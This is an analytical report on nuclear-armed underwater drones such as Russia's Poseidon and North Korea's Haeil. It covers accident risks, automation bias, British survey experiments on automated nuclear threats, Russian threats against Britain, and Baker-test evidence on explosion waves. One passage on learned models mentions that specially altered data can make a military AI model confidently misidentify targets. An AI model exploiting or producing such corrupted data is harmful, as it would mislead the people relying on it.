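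The US government adopted the recovery explanation. In October 2019 a State Department official told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction occurred while Russia was raising a nuclear-powered cruise missile that had lain on the seabed since a failed test in 2018. Russia has not confirmed this. Liang and Karamitsu's account of the explosion as a Burevestnik accident is therefore likely but not certain.

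If the American explanation is right, the reactor accident at Nyonoksa killed people who were recovering a missile lost at sea more than a year earlier. Russia would have to carry out a similar recovery after every long test of Poseidon, unless it left the reactor on the seabed. The first victims of an accident would be Russian engineers and sailors, which may partly explain why outsiders pay less attention to reactor accidents than to a stray warhead.

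Hruby also suspects that haste played a part. She notes an April 2019 fire at the plant that makes the Sarmat missile, and suggests that Russia's program may be too aggressive and bypassing safety precautions. Horowitz and colleagues predict more generally that states unsure of their ability to retaliate will accept more risk from automation than states that are confident they could. This fits North Korea better than Russia, which has plenty of other weapons that would survive an attack. If this prediction is right, the governments with the strongest motive to build nuclear drones are also the most likely to send them out before they are safe.

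### Petrov's false alarm

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty when a Soviet satellite warning system reported, at its highest confidence level, that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether an attack had begun. He later put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, but he reported a malfunction, partly because five missiles seemed too few for a first strike and ground radars had detected nothing. Sunlight reflected off high clouds had probably triggered the alarm.

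Petrov's report would not have launched anything by itself, since his superiors and the country's leaders would still have had to decide. His case is about warning systems, and it bears more on automated launch than on a drone that steers itself. It does suggest one advantage of a slow weapon that its owner can recall. If leaders reacted to a false alarm by sending out a Poseidon, they would have days rather than minutes to discover the mistake, but the extra time would help only if they could recall the drone.

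Other operators have trusted their machines more than Petrov did. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine reports even when other evidence contradicts it. In 2003, early in the Iraq War, American Patriot air defense crews shot down two friendly aircraft. In both cases a human made the final decision to fire. Army investigators found that automation bias contributed, in a unit culture of "trusting the system without question". Horowitz and colleagues also describe flight simulator experiments in which people using a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when their training indicated that the aircraft was in danger.

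A person in charge of a nuclear drone would be in a worse position than a Patriot crew. They might have no information to check for most of the journey, then receive one brief message that the drone had reached its station and identified its target. Depp and Scharre think it unrealistic to expect anyone to watch a machine for hours and then suddenly step in correctly. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports a related worry among NTI's advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not enough, since new technology can corrupt the information the human relies on.

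Better displays would help a little. The Soviet satellite had detected a flash, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a screen displaying "flash" instead of "launch" would have left the interpretation to the officer. That would take more time, because somebody would have to work out what the flash meant.

### Autopilots and learned models

Petrov's warning system, like an airliner's autopilot, followed rules that engineers had written. Such software works well in situations its designers foresaw but can fail in others, as Petrov's did when sunlight reflecting off clouds set off a false alarm. But engineers can read the rules, test them one at a time and usually work out what went wrong.

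Developers train an AI model by showing it many examples and letting it adjust millions of internal values until its answers match them. The model may be much better than any written rule at telling a warship from a freighter, but nobody can say exactly what it has learned. Horowitz and colleagues warned in 2019 that specially altered data could make such a model misidentify something with great confidence, and that there was no known cure. In 2025, SIPRI listed brittleness and lack of transparency among the weaknesses of military AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that models will become harder to debug as they grow more complex.

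What training data is available depends on the task. A navy can collect plenty of sonar recordings in peacetime to teach its drone to recognize seabeds and ships. But it can't record a harbor during a nuclear war, with wrecks on the bottom and other warheads exploding nearby, which is probably when a retaliatory drone would arrive. Training a system to warn of a nuclear attack is harder still, because there are no real examples to learn from. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that such a system could at best report that something was unusual.

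Poor data can mislead leaders even without machine learning. The KGB, the Soviet security service, ran a computer program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength and was supposed to indicate when the leadership should strike first. KGB officers tended to report what their leaders already believed, so the program confirmed the leaders' fears. Those fears peaked during a NATO exercise in November 1983, less than two months after Petrov's false alarm.

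As far as anyone can tell, these problems don't yet apply to Poseidon. Learned models become a serious worry if Russia or North Korea wants its drone to hunt ships, or if a government lets such a model decide when to launch.

### The reply: crewed weapons fail too

All of the nuclear accidents at sea described above involved crewed aircraft or vessels. A bomber crew dropped the Tybee bomb, and 42 of the 69 men on Komsomolets died. The Soviet Union also lost two missile submarines with their warheads, K-129 in 1968 and K-219 in 1986. A drone that sank would kill no sailors, and it can't get tired, panic or disobey. Horowitz and colleagues agree that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer, and that it could reduce accidents and unauthorized use in nuclear forces.

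People may also judge machines too harshly. Horowitz and colleagues cite experiments in which people lost confidence faster in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a human who made one. Members of the public fear accidents with automated nuclear weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), an article in the Texas National Security Review, describes a search that found several hundred publications on AI and nuclear weapons since 2022, most of them negative. But the search left out work by the US military and relied on a chatbot, and its results measure opinion rather than how often machines fail.

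Even some advocates of a stronger arsenal share part of this concern. Global Security Review's *The Role of Drones in Nuclear Deterrence*, co-written by Adam Lowther, who once proposed an American Dead Hand, argues that drones could help nuclear forces survive an attack but concedes that more autonomy may increase the risk of accidental or unauthorized use. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, expects the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions to outweigh the benefits. Hruby and Miller want a ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons until the technology is proven.

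It would be difficult to prove that a nuclear drone is reliable. By a statistical rule of thumb, after *n* attempts without a failure, one can be about 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 3/*n* per attempt. American missile submarines have completed more than 4,000 patrols since 1960 without the loss of a boat, so the chance of losing one on a patrol is probably below about 1 in 1,300. To show the same for Poseidon, Russia would need about 4,000 long voyages without a loss. So far it has announced one run in which Poseidon was launched from a submarine and travelled under reactor power.

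Russia could learn a lot without testing the complete weapon. It could send cheaper drones with no reactor or warhead on long voyages, count how many came back, and check how often a stop order got through at different depths. If conventional drones of similar size went years without a loss and reliably obeyed recall orders, the fear of a runaway Poseidon would look exaggerated. The results would be more persuasive if outsiders saw them, but navies rarely publish such things. American experience won't provide this evidence soon either. Scharre and Depp (2026) report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are getting lower priority at the Pentagon than intelligence analysis, planning and office work.

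A safer drone would reduce the total risk only if it replaced something more dangerous. Russia is keeping its missile submarines, so any accidents with Poseidon would add to theirs. The number of Poseidon accidents depends mostly on how the navy uses the weapon. If Poseidons stay aboard their carrier submarines except in a nuclear war, sailors remain close to the warheads, and the main peacetime hazards are reactor tests and the ordinary dangers of submarines. If Russia sends armed drones to wait off foreign coasts for weeks, every weakness in communication and navigation matters on each patrol, and another navy may find a stray drone before Russia does.

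## Whether automated nuclear threats make people back down

Fear that a nuclear weapon might escape its owner's control could also help a blackmailer, if it makes the other side give way sooner. As far as anyone knows, no government has threatened another with a launch system that would act by itself, so there is no direct historical test. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) therefore studied the question through three surveys in Britain, two of the public and one of Members of Parliament (MPs). Their article, *Delegating Destruction*, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal International Organization. They registered their predictions before collecting any answers, which keeps researchers from changing their predictions to fit the results, and they have posted their data for others to check.

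### A Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030

The scenario is set in 2030. Russia, with Putin still president, has invaded Estonia. The war in Ukraine formally ended in 2025, with Russia holding large parts of the east. That last detail has already turned out to be wrong, but everyone read the same background, so it shouldn't affect the comparisons.

Everyone first read a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons. In it, Putin tells NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia and adds that Russian radars and satellites could detect such an attack. In the public surveys, respondents then read one of two explicit threats. In both, Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign of an attack. Schwartz and Horowitz chose "at least one" because a threat of an all-out attack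 would be harder to believe.

Half the respondents read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would decide instead, and that Russia's AI systems would launch automatically if its early-warning systems detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Both groups read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that Putin had given the order. The second group also read that intelligence had confirmed the system was on.

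Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line, and the chance that it would use one by mistake even if NATO stayed out. They also rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they supported or opposed Britain joining its allies in crossing the line.

The intelligence reports tilt this test in favor of automation, because a real government could not be sure that the system existed. If ministers thought the system was only 50% likely to be real, it might cause about half as much extra fear.

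### The two surveys of the public

The first survey, in September 2023, had 800 respondents, recruited online to match the census on sex, age and ethnicity. After the vague warning, 35% put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line above 50%. After an explicit threat, 56% did, and support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. People also became less willing to help Estonia by military means that Putin had not ruled out. Everyone read the vague version first, so some people may have changed their answers partly because they could see what had changed in the story.

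People who read about the automated system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. They were also more likely to strongly oppose crossing the line (20%, compared with 10.9%), but overall support for crossing it was between 42% and 47% in both groups.

Schwartz and Horowitz attribute only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to fight to the belief that Russia would really fire. Fear of accidents is an obvious candidate to explain the rest. People who read about the automated system put the chance of mistaken nuclear use more than 13 points higher than people who did not.

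In the earlier island calculation, a target had reason to give way only if complying lowered the chance of a strike by enough. Here automation raised the perceived chance of a strike by about 12 points if NATO fought and about 13 if it stayed out. Because the difference between the two did not grow, automation gave people no extra reason to back down by that calculation, yet they were more willing to. They may have reacted to the total danger rather than the part Britain could control. If governments do the same, brinkmanship works better than the calculation suggests. Respondents may also have assumed that Russia would switch the system off once NATO gave in, which would make complying safer than their answers about accidents imply.

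The second survey, in February 2024, had about 1,060 respondents and tested whether the first result depended on its wording. Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentence saying that a computer would make the final decision, and the matching sentence about Putin, since a real system might let someone override it. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible and more likely to cause an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz's August 2026 article reports a credibility gap of a little over 13 points in a survey of more than 1,000 people, which is probably this one. Respondents were also somewhat less willing to cross the line, but that difference could have arisen by chance.

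Neither survey's results depended consistently on how hawkish people were, whether they supported NATO, or how much they thought they knew about AI.

### What MPs said

A government's decision to fight depends more on politicians than on the public, so in October 2024 the polling company YouGov put the scenario to 117 MPs, using the milder wording. Labour MPs made up about 67% of the sample, close to their 61% share of the House of Commons. Because the sample was small, Schwartz and Horowitz had each MP respond to both explicit threats, in random order. Comparing each MP's two answers removes differences between MPs, which makes a small effect easier to detect.

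On average, MPs put the chance of nuclear use at nearly the same level whether Putin controlled the launch (38.5%) or a computer did (39.1%). Their estimates of an accident were also close, at 26.3% and 28.2%. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line when the threat was automated, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 117.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
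|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Wording | Says whether Putin or a computer decides | Leaves out that sentence | Leaves out that sentence |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 38.5% with Putin in control, 39.1% with automation; not significant |
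| Willingness to cross the line | Lower with automation | Lower, but not significant | About 9 points lower with automation |
| Chance of an accident | More than 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | 26.3% with Putin in control, 28.2% with automation; not significant |

According to the theory, automation makes a threat more believable, and the target backs down because it believes the threat. Only the 2023 survey, which had the strongest wording, found both effects. In 2024, the public found the automated threat more believable but was not clearly more willing to back down, while MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent", which seems fair.

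The size of automation's effect also depends on how support is measured. When MPs are counted simply as supporting or not supporting crossing the line, automation lowered support by about nine points, and an explicit, automated threat lowered it by 13.3 points compared with the vague warning. Automation therefore appears to account for most of the effect. But on the full seven-point scale, making Putin's threat explicit moved MPs by 0.39 of a point, and automating it moved them by only another 0.18, about half as much.

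### Why MPs might give way to a threat they don't find more believable

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two explanations. The first is that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an automated system, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. Two MPs might both estimate 39%, but one might be fairly confident while the other thinks the true figure could be 10% or 80%. They should act alike if they consider only expected loss, but people often dislike a gamble whose odds they don't know.

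They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that it is safer to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. But if any chance of nuclear war were reason enough to back down, Britain should also give way when Putin keeps control of the launch, and again when he makes his next demand. Automation added little to the MPs' worry, since they put the chance of nuclear use at 38.5% even with a human in charge.

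The other explanation is that MPs who abandon Estonia have to defend that choice to voters, and an unprecedented machine is a better excuse than a familiar kind of threat. Earlier research by Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky on American opinion found that a president who backs down loses less public support if he can point to new information. This explanation fits the odd pattern in the results, because an excuse is useful whether or not the threat is more believable. It also fits MPs better than members of the public, who have no voters to answer to. The surveys do not test it, but one way to do so would be to ask some MPs to imagine deciding in secret.

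A third possibility is that some MPs, reading both versions side by side, noticed the change in wording and felt they ought to respond to it. Schwartz and Horowitz cite research in which telling respondents what the experimenters hoped to find barely changed their answers. That makes this explanation less likely, but the effect consists of only about ten MPs, so a few trying to be helpful could account for it.

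A nine-point shift among MPs also does not mean that Britain would be nine points more likely to abandon Estonia. If 70% of the Commons favored fighting, losing nine points would leave a large majority, but at 52% it would reverse the outcome. Weeks after the survey, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said that irresponsible Russian rhetoric would not deter Britain from supporting Ukraine. He was answering vaguer threats in a war where no British troops were fighting, so his remark is weak evidence of how he would have treated an automated one.

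### The price of making the threat

A country can frighten people into giving way with a threat and still end up worse off if they then arm themselves. In the 2023 survey, an explicit nuclear threat made people see Russia as more dangerous than the vague warning did. It also made more people want to raise defense spending significantly and fewer want Britain to give up its nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz expected automation to make this backlash worse, but it made no significant difference. They think the explicit threat had already alarmed people so much that automation could add little. If they are right, a British leader who has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat would face almost no extra backlash at home for automating it. But a leader who would otherwise have stayed vague, as most leaders do, would face the full backlash against an explicit threat.

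The backlash would also come later than the benefit, since new ships and missiles take years to build and Russia would want Estonia within weeks. A leader who thinks mainly about the present crisis might accept the later backlash. MPs were not asked these questions because the survey had limited space. No survey of British opinion can measure how China or India would respond to a government that had handed nuclear launch to a computer, and their reaction could harm Russia more.

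### What the surveys do and don't tell about drones

These experiments tested reactions to automated launch and did not include nuclear drones. Respondents imagined a computer that fires at the first sign of NATO aircraft. With a Poseidon launched by a submarine crew, humans would decide to launch, and the drone would then travel for days. The experiments did not test whether respondents would find that more or less frightening than automated launch.

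The results apply best to a drone that would attack at a set time unless Moscow called it off, since a strike could follow without a further decision. They apply poorly to a drone that waits offshore for an order, because somebody in Moscow still has to choose, much as in the version where Putin keeps control. The weaker 2024 result is a reason for caution, because respondents became less clearly willing to give way once the scenario stopped ruling out a human override, and a drone's owner would usually want to be able to recall it.

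The surveys also come only from Britain, an unusual case because it has its own nuclear weapons and would be deciding whether to defend another country. Estonians might resist more stubbornly because their own country would be at stake, while a government with no nuclear weapons and no firm ally might give way more easily. Respondents risk nothing by saying they would back down or stand firm, and they don't have the days of intelligence reports and calls from allies that a cabinet would have.

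A survey could easily test the effect of drones directly. It could keep the invasion of Estonia as its scenario and tell one group that Russia has missiles ready, a second that a nuclear drone is waiting off the British coast for orders, and a third that the drone will explode on Friday unless Moscow recalls it. If the third group were much more willing to back down, and Estonians and Poles responded the same way as Britons, the case that drones are effective for blackmail would be considerably stronger.

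### How often nuclear threats have worked

Historical threats involved decisions with real consequences, but no automated systems or drones. Sechser and Fuhrmann's 2013 study covered more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behavior. Nuclear states succeeded about one time in five, compared with nearly one time in three for states without nuclear weapons.

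Nuclear states may make more ambitious demands or threaten more stubborn opponents, so their lower success rate does not show that nuclear weapons weaken threats. After adjusting for such differences as far as they could, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than those from other states.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable conclusion about the usefulness of nuclear weapons in a crisis. He studied crises in which both sides were nuclear-armed, counting each participant in each crisis separately, for a total of 52 observations. The side with more warheads achieved its main aims about 54% of the time, and the side with fewer about 15%.

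The two studies could both be right, because they address different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helps a state get its way by threatening other states, most of which had no nuclear weapons. Kroenig asked whether having more nuclear weapons than a nuclear-armed opponent helps. His sample is small, though, and its cases are not independent, because one side's victory in a crisis is usually the other side's defeat. His result also depends a good deal on a few confrontations from the years when the United States had many times more warheads than the Soviet Union. Schwartz and Horowitz also cite work by David Logan that disputes the importance of nuclear superiority.

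Sechser and Fuhrmann's finding is the relevant one for a country like the neighbor with the island, and it gives a nuclear state little reason for confidence that a threat would work. Kroenig's finding matters more to a contest between Moscow and Washington over Estonia. By his reasoning, Poseidon would hardly affect that contest, because a few dozen extra warheads would not noticeably change the balance between the two arsenals.

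Both data sets probably miss some successes. If a small state never raises a claim against a nuclear neighbor because it expects a threat, there is no threat to count. Governments may also make threats in private, and a leader who gives in to one has good reason to keep quiet about it.

### Poseidon and British support for Ukraine

Russian threats to use Poseidon against Britain are public, so they can be compared with Britain's later policy. The Insider reports that in 2022 the state television host Dmitry Kiselyov claimed that exploding a Poseidon off the British coast could raise a tsunami capable of destroying the island. Over the next year or so, Britain promised Ukraine rocket launchers, Challenger tanks and Storm Shadow cruise missiles, all more powerful than what it had sent before.

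Topky's *Šokujúce slová z Moskvy*, a Slovak news report, describes a later broadcast on which the host Vladimir Solovyov argued with Sergei Karaganov, a Russian foreign policy analyst, about whom Russia should hit first if it attacked Europe. Solovyov wanted Britain, and said one Poseidon would be enough. The report also covers Karaganov's earlier interview with the American broadcaster Tucker Carlson, in which he said that strikes on Europe would follow if the West did not stop the war in Ukraine. Unlike Solovyov's remark, Karaganov's threat included a demand, which European governments did not meet.

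Threats in the summer of 2026 also came from more senior figures. In late July, after Andy Burnham became prime minister and declared his support for Ukraine, Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, wrote that Russia should encourage whatever made life in Britain as hard as possible. According to Vesti.ru, he mentioned economic crises and strikes by refuse workers, then said that Poseidon was still the best tool. The joke about refuse workers makes it hard to read this as a serious warning, and Medvedev has no authority to launch weapons.

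In August, Solovyov called for giving the British three days to learn to breathe under water. He set a deadline but made no demand that Britain could meet to avoid the punishment, so this was not coercion in the usual sense. According to the Ukrainian news site Novyny Planety, he also wanted Russia to attack British arms factories, sink ships carrying weapons to Ukraine and expel British journalists. The site notes that his words did not mean the Kremlin had decided anything.

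The Russian embassy in London came closer to a real threat because it tied the punishment to British behavior, warning that the consequences would be worse the more Britain helped Kyiv. The Greek site Gazzetta reported that the embassy also called Britain an accomplice in Ukraine's drone attacks and accused it of choosing escalation. But the embassy did not say what the consequences would be, and Solovyov and Medvedev, not the embassy, had named Poseidon.

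The British defense ministry replied that support for Ukraine would continue. Burnham then went to Kyiv for Ukraine's independence day on August 24, his first trip abroad as prime minister. He said there that Russia should not doubt Britain's resolve and that Britain would not back down until there was a just and lasting peace, according to the Greek site Enikos. No reported British decision changed after the threats, which if anything gave the new prime minister a chance to look firm.

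Britain may still have held back from something it would otherwise have done. NATO countries have kept their own troops out of the fighting since 2022, and fear of nuclear war is surely one reason. But Russia's missiles caused that fear long before Poseidon had run on its reactor. Poseidon would have made a difference only if one experimental drone alarmed some British minister who wasn't already worried about those missiles.

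### The October 2025 test and Donald Trump

Putin's announcement in October 2025 that Poseidon had run on nuclear power looked more like a signal from someone who could act on it. He made it a few days after the announcement of the Burevestnik cruise missile's long flight. Trump had just put a planned summit in Budapest on hold and imposed his first major sanctions on Russia since returning to office. The Associated Press (Newsday, 2025) interpreted the Poseidon announcement as another message that Russia would not soften its demands over Ukraine.

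The clearest immediate response was a threat to match Russia. Within about a day, Trump said he had told the Pentagon to start testing American nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, though his officials later played down the idea of nuclear explosions. The sanctions on the oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil went ahead in November.

Later in November the Trump administration circulated a peace plan that many European officials thought favored Moscow. Trump had been pressing Ukraine to make concessions since early that year, and nothing connects the plan to the drone test, so it is weak evidence for the blackmail theory. Putin had attached no demand to the test, and if Russia means Poseidon mainly for retaliation, the lack of concessions is not a failure.

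### Haeil and allied exercises

North Korea's aim is easier to identify, because it has demanded for decades that the United States and South Korea stop their joint exercises, which it calls rehearsals for an invasion. It announced the first Haeil test in March 2023, just as Freedom Shield, a large joint exercise, was ending. In January 2024 it said another test was a response to naval drills by the United States, South Korea and Japan.

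The exercises grew, with 48 field drills in Freedom Shield in March 2024, about twice as many as the year before. In June 2024 the United States, South Korea and Japan held the first of a new series, Freedom Edge, at sea, in the air and in cyberspace. The United States had also sent a ballistic missile submarine to Busan, the sort of port that North Korea's Haeil drone is supposed to threaten, in July 2023. It was the first such visit to South Korea in more than 40 years.

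North Korea's Haeil drone had little to do with the allies' decision to enlarge their exercises. They were responding mostly to the dozens of ballistic missiles that North Korea fired in 2022 and 2023. The Haeil tests announced alongside missile launches added to Seoul's existing worries. The allies might have enlarged their exercises even more without those tests, but there is no sign of it, and South Korea's military publicly doubted that the drone could do what the North claimed.

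In August 2025 South Korea scaled down one exercise, postponing about half of some 40 field drills until September, officially because of extreme heat. A likelier reason than the Haeil drone is that the new president, Lee Jae-myung, wanted better relations with the North. North Korea had last announced a Haeil test 19 months earlier.

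## How much damage an underwater nuclear drone would do, and how well it can be predicted

A government deciding whether to defy a nuclear drone would have little evidence of what the weapon could do to its coast. Poseidon would be the only strategic nuclear weapon designed to explode under water, according to a brief from the Hertie School, a university in Berlin. The United States exploded five nuclear weapons under water between 1946 and 1962, none larger than about 30 kilotons. The lowest yield commonly reported for Poseidon is 2 megatons, more than 60 times as much.

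### The Baker test

In the Baker test on July 25, 1946, American forces exploded a bomb of about 20 kilotons underwater in the lagoon of Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The lagoon was about 60 meters deep, and about 90 target vessels were anchored around the bomb. *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions*, a chapter of the US government's handbook on weapon effects, bases its account of shallow underwater explosions mainly on this test.

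The bomb created a bubble of hot gas and steam that lit up the lagoon for a few thousandths of a second. The water absorbed nearly all the heat, so an underwater explosion doesn't cause the burns and fires that killed so many people in Hiroshima. The growing bubble drove a shock wave through the water, as a depth charge does, and part of the shock passed into the air. An early American assessment, in the human rights group ICAAD's archive of Marshall Islands documents, estimated that a 20-kiloton bomb exploded under water would produce an air blast equivalent to about 4 kilotons.

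When the bubble broke the surface, water rushed into the hole and shot upwards in a hollow column about 1.8 kilometers high and 600 meters across, containing roughly a million tons of water. Radioactive gas and debris escaped through the middle and formed a cloud, together with chalky sediment from the lagoon floor. The sediment was later found on the decks of ships.

The column then fell back, and a ring of mist called the base surge rolled outwards from its foot. The mist was dense enough to flow over the sea almost like a liquid. It formed 10 to 12 seconds after the explosion, moved off at about 100 kilometers per hour, and was more than 5 kilometers across within four minutes. Rain fell from the clouds for nearly an hour.

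The base surge is the main radiation danger to people nearby. According to the handbook, it is most dangerous in the first five to ten minutes and remains a decreasing hazard for half an hour or more. Its droplets can evaporate before the radioactivity has faded, leaving an invisible cloud of particles that drifts downwind, so people who went outside when the mist cleared could still be in danger. American civil defense advice for any nuclear explosion is to get inside a solid building and stay there for at least a day.

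### Ships that nobody could clean

Baker sank several large ships, including the battleship Arkansas and the aircraft carrier Saratoga. The spray engulfed about half the target fleet, according to a 1946 official account that the National Security Archive has put online.

Radiation readings from four of the ships, also in the ICAAD archive, were very uneven and did not simply fall with distance. Aboard a landing craft 2.2 kilometers from the explosion, the rate peaked after two minutes at 4,000 roentgens per hour, which would have given a person on deck a probably fatal dose in under ten minutes if it had lasted. Aboard the transport ship Crittenden, 1.5 kilometers from the explosion, the rate peaked at only 180 roentgens per hour.

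Sailors boarded the surviving ships within days and tried to wash them, first with fire hoses and then with soap, lye and whatever else they had. This reduced the radioactivity but did not remove it, because it had lodged in paint, rust and wood. Stafford Warren, the doctor responsible for radiation safety, also warned that the ships carried plutonium, which the crews' instruments could not detect. The task force gave up on August 10, and a planned third test never took place. The Navy eventually sank most of the surviving ships, and only nine went to scrapyards.

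A navy today would be better prepared, since in 1946 hardly anyone had planned for contamination on this scale. But a port has drains, warehouses and soil, which are harder to wash than a steel deck. After the Fukushima reactor accident in 2011, Japan spent years cleaning roofs and stripping topsoil from fields. Contamination from an underwater explosion in a harbor could therefore close the port for much longer than it would take to repair the quays.

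### How fast the waves shrank

The wave measurements at Baker are the best evidence for judging the "radioactive tsunami" that Russian and North Korean media have promised. Together, the handbook and the other two accounts give wave heights at five distances.

| Distance from the explosion | Greatest wave height | Height × distance (m²) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 305 m | 29 m | About 8,700 | *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* |
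| 1.6 km | 6 m | About 9,800 | ICAAD |
| 3.2 km | 3 m | About 9,800 | ICAAD |
| About 5 km (beach of Bikini Island) | 2 m | About 10,000 | National Security Archive |
| 6.7 km | 1.8 m | About 12,000 | *Descriptions of Nuclear Explosions* |

The third column barely changes, which means that the height fell roughly in proportion to distance. With both in meters, a fair summary is

*H* ≈ 10,000 / *r*

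where *H* is the height of the highest wave and *r* the distance from the explosion. At 10 kilometers the rule gives a wave of about 1 meter. The 1946 account reports that the waves did not pass over Bikini Island, which is only a few meters high.

Waves from an explosion shrink as they travel for two reasons. First, they spread out in a ring, so the same energy has to cover a longer circle. This alone would reduce their height only with the square root of the distance. Second, the explosion makes waves of many different lengths, and the longer ones travel faster, so the group stretches out and its energy is divided among more waves, each of them lower. At Baker, the highest wave at 6.7 kilometers was the ninth to arrive.

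A bigger bomb makes bigger waves, but not in proportion to its yield. *Chronological Development of Shallow Underwater Burst*, a timeline from the 1962 edition of the same handbook, gives a height of about 13 meters at 1.6 kilometers for a 100-kiloton explosion. Nobody in the United States had tested so large a weapon under water, so this is a calculation. It is a little over twice Baker's height for five times the yield, which suggests that height grows with the square root of the yield:

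*H* ≈ (10,000 / *r*) × √(*W* / 20)

with *W* in kilotons. For 2 megatons, this gives about 10 meters at a distance of 10 kilometers and 1 meter at 100 kilometers. For 100 megatons, it gives about 70 meters and 7 meters.

Extrapolating the rule from 20 kilotons to 100 megatons is crude, but it is enough to test the most famous claim. *What is Russia's Poseidon nuclear drone* (Huet, 2022) reports that Dmitry Kiselyov's 2022 threat to Britain assumed a 100-megaton Poseidon and a wave up to 500 meters high. By the rule, such an explosion would produce a 500-meter wave only within about 1.4 kilometers. It could not produce one near Britain at all, because most of the surrounding sea is less than 200 meters deep and, on a gentle slope, a wave breaks once its height reaches about four fifths of the water's depth.

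### Explosion waves and earthquake tsunamis

A tsunami does not have to be high to be dangerous. *Water Waves* (2022), a theoretical study, describes two tsunamis that began near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, in 2006 and 2007. The sea surface rose only about 2 to 3 meters where they started, but their wavelengths were about 76 and 117 kilometers, because an earthquake lifts or drops a strip of seabed that can be hundreds of kilometers long.

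Baker's waves were probably a few hundred meters long, about the width of the column that made them. If two crests are both 1 meter high, one 50 kilometers long holds about 250 times as much water per meter of coast as one 200 meters long. The long crest keeps flooding inland for many minutes, while the short one breaks and drains away. Long waves also lose very little energy on the way to shore, according to *Evaluation of tsunami wave energy generated by earthquakes* (2018), a study of the coasts of Iran and Pakistan.

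Le Mehaute and Wang (1996) reviewed the theory and experiments for the US Defense Nuclear Agency in *Water Waves Generated by Underwater Explosions*. They expected the waves to damage coastal installations about as large storm waves do, and to overtop some sand dunes on the American East Coast. Explosion waves are high but short, and they lose most of their energy on the continental shelf, the shallow ledge around most continents, first by dragging on the seabed and then by breaking well before they reach land. American military planners had once taken the comparison with tsunamis seriously. They knew that a tsunami only a foot high in deep water could run 20 feet up a shore, so a 100-foot wave from an explosion seemed able to devastate land far from the coast.

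The study was written for a military sponsor that needed to know what such a weapon could do to its own bases, so there was little reason to understate the danger. It also acknowledges weaknesses in its results. Waves lose less energy over a steep, narrow shelf like the one off California, and the calculations extrapolate from chemical explosions to nuclear ones and from ordinary storm waves to waves nobody has observed. The study claims only that its figures have the right order of magnitude, which leaves it uncertain whether a sea wall would hold, but not whether a country would survive.

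Later modeling mostly supports them. *Air-burst Generated Tsunamis* (2017) simulated an asteroid exploding above the Pacific off Washington State. Waves near the explosion were more than 10 meters high, but they shrank quickly and reflected off the simulated coast without flooding it. An explosion in the air pushes down on the sea instead of blowing a hole in it, so the simulation is only an analogy for an underwater explosion. The Insider cites calculations and modeling of underwater nuclear explosions that also rule out a catastrophic radioactive tsunami.

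### The case for a nuclear tsunami

Some physicists still think a very large weapon could cause a destructive tsunami. Pulse's *Putin's nuclear 'doomsday machine' could trigger 300-foot tsunamis*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, quotes Rex Richardson, a physicist who researches nuclear weapons. He said a weapon of 20 to 50 megatons close to the coast could match the energy of the tsunami that killed more than 15,000 people in Japan in 2011. He thought the waves could reach 100 meters, because waves grow taller as the water gets shallower.

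Greg Spriggs, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, disagreed in the same article. He said a 50-megaton explosion "could possibly induce a tsunami" but estimated that about 650 kilotons of its energy, a little over 1%, would reach the shore, since much of it would head out to sea. He thought even the largest weapon was unlikely to cause a significant tsunami because its energy would be tiny compared with a natural tsunami's.

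A rough calculation suggests that Spriggs is right about a 2-megaton weapon but less clearly right about a 50-megaton one. *Tidal energy and Thermal Runaway* (Pulgam, Sudhir and Kataria, 2025), a short article in a student journal, estimates that each wave of the 2011 tsunami brought the energy of about 4.5 kilotons of TNT to every kilometer of shore. At that rate, the 650 kilotons from a 50-megaton weapon would be enough for about 140 kilometers of coast. If a 2-megaton weapon delivered the same share of its energy, it would be enough for less than 6 kilometers.

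Richardson's comparison of energies is not absurd, but it assumes a warhead at least ten times as large as most experts expect. It also leaves out what happens to short waves on the continental shelf. If Le Mehaute and Wang are right, these waves lose much of their energy by breaking and stirring up sand before they reach the coast.

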